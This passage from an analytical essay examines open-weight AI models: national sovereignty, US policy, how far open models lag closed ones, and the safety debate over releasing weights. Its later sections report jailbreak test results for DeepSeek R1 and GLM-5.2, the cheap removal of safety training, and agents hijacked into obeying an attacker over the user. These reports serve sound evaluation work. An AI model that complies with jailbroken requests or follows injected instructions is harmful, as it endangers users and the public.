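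Most of those chips come from American companies, and the US government can restrict their sale. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that the Biden administration had ordered limits on exports of AI chips to some EU members, and that EU officials were pressing the Trump administration to reverse them. The limits never took effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Until then, some European governments that could download R1 freely faced possible American limits on the chips needed to run it at scale.

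Skills are another constraint. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint, from 27% of respondents, was the cost of infrastructure or computing.

Open models also become outdated. Chikirou asked the hearing what had become of Bloom, a large open language model that French public research had supported. Bouverot said it still existed, but Chikirou replied that she had checked the day before and it did not. Bouverot was right, since anyone could still download Bloom from Hugging Face. But Chikirou had a point too, because a country can keep a model indefinitely and still have nothing competitive if nobody builds a successor.

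The major open-weight models released since R1 have come overwhelmingly from China. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of important open-weight releases. It lists nine after R1, from April 2025 to August 2026, of which eight are Chinese and one is American. None is European, and Mistral last appears in December 2023. Of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, eight were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those.

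R1 showed that latecomers could catch up, but those that have since reached the top level are mostly Chinese companies with large resources. Other countries can use these companies' models without permission but have no way to make them release new ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If so, a state that relies on foreign open weights should worry less about losing the models it has than about its suppliers deciding that free releases no longer pay.

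### American policy on open models

American policy became more favourable to open models after the Paris summit. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to develop them but left the decision to release a model to its developer. The reasoning was partly that open models could become global standards in business and research, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. This idea of sovereignty differs from the French one because it treats open weights as a way to gain influence abroad.

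OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 seems to have contributed to the decision to release it. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source and needed a different strategy.

Support in Washington was not secure, however. Mozilla's Krikorian wrote in September 2026 that Washington had debated a ban in the previous six weeks and decided against it, and that another major American laboratory had returned to open weights in the same period. A ban could not have recalled copies already downloaded, but it might have cut off future American releases, which matter to governments that want open weights and distrust Chinese ones.

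### How far open models lag

The disadvantage of relying on open weights depends partly on how long they take to match the best closed models. The gap in scores used to be much wider. On SemiAnalysis's average of four benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, on tests suited to the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Open models had therefore nearly caught up with GPT-4o before R1, although OpenAI had released o1 by then.

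Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Mozilla used data from the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, with nine public ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. For the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and counted the days since a closed model had first reached them.

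| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
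| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Mozilla's figure can be turned into a difference in ability. The length of task that closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months gives them an advantage of

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task half the time, the best open model can do the same with a task of about seven hours. Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can complete was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is fragile, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown slightly from an earlier figure of three months.

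The private benchmarks probably better predict how models will perform on new work, because developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or by accident. The longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores overstate how capable open models are. Even so, a nine-month delay would hardly matter to an office that sorts letters or translates forms. It would matter more for defending government networks or reading very long files. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, compared with 41% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

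The choice of supplier also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. A government that refused Chinese weights and used Amazon's Ergo instead would be almost twice as far behind on Raschka's measure.

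## Whether open weights are safe to release

Open models trail the best closed ones by some months. This lag puts governments that rely on open weights at a disadvantage, but it gives security agencies and software companies time to learn what a new capability can do before anyone can download it. Well before R1, people disagreed about how much protection was needed, and both sides had published their main arguments by the time the Paris summit opened.

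### The case for caution

Yoshua Bengio's panel finished writing the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) on 5 December 2024, more than six weeks before R1 came out, so the panel's argument about open weights was not influenced by R1. The report mentions R1 only in a note that Bengio added as chair, which cites it as a sign that researchers were making reasoning models cheaper to use.

Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which will stop many casual users, but other people will have kept copies. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, fits on a USB stick. Developers train both open and closed models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can undo that training without the developer knowing. Ordinary flaws also last longer in open models, because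 the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, while a company that runs a closed model can correct it for every customer at once.

Bengio was blunter when he spoke for himself. When he presented the findings in Paris on 6 February, he warned that the race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). In an interview, he called cheap open-weight models like DeepSeek's "a double-edged sword" that terrorists might use for disinformation, cyberattacks or biological weapons (VinFuture Prize, *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*).

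In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from later in 2025, Bengio also said that his own group did safety research on open models and that such models help to share power. He worried most that someone who wanted to destroy humanity might get hold of a very powerful model and give it that goal, and he added that models of that kind were "not yet out". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published a month after the summit, similarly accepts that open weights bring clear benefits, but argues that it would be irresponsible to release a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, such as one with expert-level skill in virology. Neither argument implies that DeepSeek should have withheld R1, unless R1 was already that capable.

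Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted more attention to keeping democracies ahead in AI, to security risks and to economic disruption, and he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. He did not mention DeepSeek or open weights, so his statement criticizes open release only indirectly. But his demands would be harder to meet with open models, because a safety plan binds only the company that wrote it, not the people who download the model. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this question.

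### The case for openness

The opposing case also predated R1, and Mozilla and Columbia University organised much of it. In October 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, they coordinated an open letter, eventually signed by more than 1,800 people, which called openness "an antidote not a poison". On 19 November 2024 they brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports that the meeting's research agenda informed parts of the Paris summit.

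The participants thought that outsiders make models safer by examining them. Some of that work requires access to the model itself. For example, Google's Gemma Scope helps researchers identify interpretable features inside the company's open Gemma models, which they could not do by sending questions to a closed service.

François and colleagues also argued that safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model itself. A hospital's chatbot, for example, may have filters on its inputs and outputs, staff who review its answers, and limits on what it can do. Many closed models come with some of these protections, but people who deploy an open model often have to find their own. The group conceded that the available tools were immature, often incompatible, and included few tests for languages other than English.

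ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the summit, was an attempt to fill that gap. It develops free, open-source online safety tools, beginning with ones that detect and report child sexual abuse material. Its backers included Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropies, and it had raised about $27 million. Such tools help a small company that wants to run an open model responsibly, but they do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not install them.

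The argument that open weights spread power more widely is harder to dismiss. Bengio's panel cited an estimate that computing alone for one of Google's Gemini models cost $191 million. Most universities and many states cannot afford to train a leading model at that price, but open weights let them use and adapt one. The panel was less sure that open release weakens the largest developers, because they can adopt outsiders' improvements for free and recruit people who already know their models.

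### Marginal risk

The claim that open models add little danger rests on the idea of marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure, and Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the record of an earlier Columbia meeting, list its six steps:

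1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Check how well existing defences already deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Two cases in the first *International AI Safety Report* show that no single verdict fits all open models. In early studies with chatbots from 2023, people who had a chatbot and the internet found information related to biological weapons about as often as people who had only the internet, so the added risk appeared small. But open image generators such as Stable Diffusion led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

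In 2024 there was little evidence for most threats. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, also weighed marginal risks against marginal benefits that year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous. This mostly showed that nobody had measured the risk well, though advocates of openness sometimes treat it as a finding that the risk is low.

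In January 2025, Bengio's panel reported broad agreement that marginal risk was the right test. Kapoor helped write the panel's report and took part in both Columbia meetings, so the two sides overlapped. They still disagree about what to compare a new model with.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and how much risk this seems to add depends on which models it is compared with. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a test of how far a model can get in building attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so it seems to add nothing to what those closed models can do. However, CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability,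 and the public versions have them on. For an attacker whom OpenAI and Anthropic would block, the relevant comparison is with earlier open models, and GLM-5.2 was probably more capable at cyberattacks than any of them.

The baseline also rises with every release. CFG, a European think tank, calls it a "moving target". Suppose that each new model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, and that everyone regards 5% as acceptable. After n releases the risk is

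$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.05^n$$

and after 15 it has doubled, although no single release looked alarming. Bengio's panel therefore wanted companies or regulators to decide in advance how much total risk they would tolerate. Better defences can lower the risk in the meantime, so it need not keep growing, but a comparison with last month's model will not reveal whether it has.

### What the tests of DeepSeek's models measured

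The best-known safety test of R1 came out within days of the model's release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated program to try to get past R1's safeguards with 50 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. R1 refused none of the 50. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that the same attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% of the time against four other models. According to Futurism, the model with the 96% rate was Llama 3.1.

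The test used 50 requests, so R1 and Llama differed by only two refusals. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be due to chance. R1 and Llama were the only open-weight models in the test and did worst, but this is weak evidence that openness was to blame, because two models are very few and the three closed models other than o1 failed at least 36% of the time. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safeguards, but the test could not establish this because it did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways. Cisco also sells software that protects AI systems.

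In February 2025, researchers at the University of Bristol found that reasoning models refused harmful requests more often than other models, but that their written reasoning could contain harmful information that the final answer left out. The company behind a closed model can hide this reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

DeepSeek published its own assessment of R1's safety in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when R1 ran with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. They acknowledged that people could still get dangerous answers out of R1, that its stronger reasoning made such answers more practical to carry out, and that further training could weaken its protections. DeepSeek's rating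 of its own model deserves some suspicion, but the company had little reason to invent these weaknesses.

Later that month the US government published a larger comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The most secure of the three was R1-0528, an updated version of R1. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This kind of hijacking endangers honest customers, but it has little to do with whether terrorists can use the model.

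NIST's announcement was openly political, with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even so, the gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones is too large to be explained by how the results were presented. But one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, so the evaluation compared developers from two countries and cannot isolate the effect of openness. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran model weights themselves instead of using the companies' services, so the DeepSeek results leave out any protection that its own service provides.

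The 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is further evidence that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even under attack, and no publicly known method of hijacking agents worked on it. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

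CAISI describes such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the testers only sent it requests, while people who run the weights themselves can remove the safeguards. Refusal tests therefore show how much care a developer took and what a casual user might get, but they are a poor measure of what a determined group could do with the weights.

Closed models are not secure either. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A closed model's maker can notice repeated attempts and shut the account, whereas people running their own copy of an open model can try as often as they like. This is probably a bigger advantage of closed models than any difference in how often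 they refuse.

### Safeguards that survive release

Safety training is cheap to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed it from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Others removed a closed model's protections through its maker's customisation service, so the weakness is not unique to open weights. However, a company can withdraw such a service, which it cannot do with weights that people have already downloaded.

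One response is to alter the model as an attacker might, then test it before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that even versions deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second from Bengio's panel, treats this as progress but warns that it is still hard to judge how well safeguards would hold against real attackers.

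Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The second report cites research that found this ten times as effective as defences added later at resisting harmful retraining. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers careful selection of training data one of the two most important techniques for open models. The other is giving auditors full access to the model, which measures the risk but doesn't reduce it.

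*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also ranks filtering among the most durable defences. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It reports that filtering caused no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio's panel warned that filtering may also remove useful abilities. Even after filtering, a capable model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it.

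Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. It should work better where the danger comes from specialised facts that few ordinary users need, as in parts of virology.

### Attackers and defenders

Removing knowledge of cyberattacks from a model also hurts defenders, who use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. An open model lets a hospital or small software company search its own code for flaws without sending it to anyone else. AI has already found previously unknown flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a Google system that reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one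 in 2025. But the same ability helps attackers, and finding a flaw benefits defenders only if they fix it and everyone installs the fix in time.

The comparison with security tools is much weaker in biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. Bengio's panel cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The case for caution is therefore strongest for biological weapons, even though the early chatbot studies found little added risk. Those studies used models from 2023 and are a poor guide to models released three years later.

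By late 2026 some developers of open models had accepted part of this case. Tse and colleagues recommend treating a model with open weights as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers cannot control what happens to open weights after release. They also support releasing models in stages, which gives defenders a head start before the weights become public. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, first to vetted security partners, then to customers through its own service, and finally to everyone as downloadable weights.

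Holding back a model's weights gives defenders time to prepare only until a competitor releases an equally capable open model. If one company waits a month but another publishes after a week, defenders get only that week. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standards. CFG complains that DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open models without publishing safety evaluations comparable to those for a similar model released a few weeks earlier.
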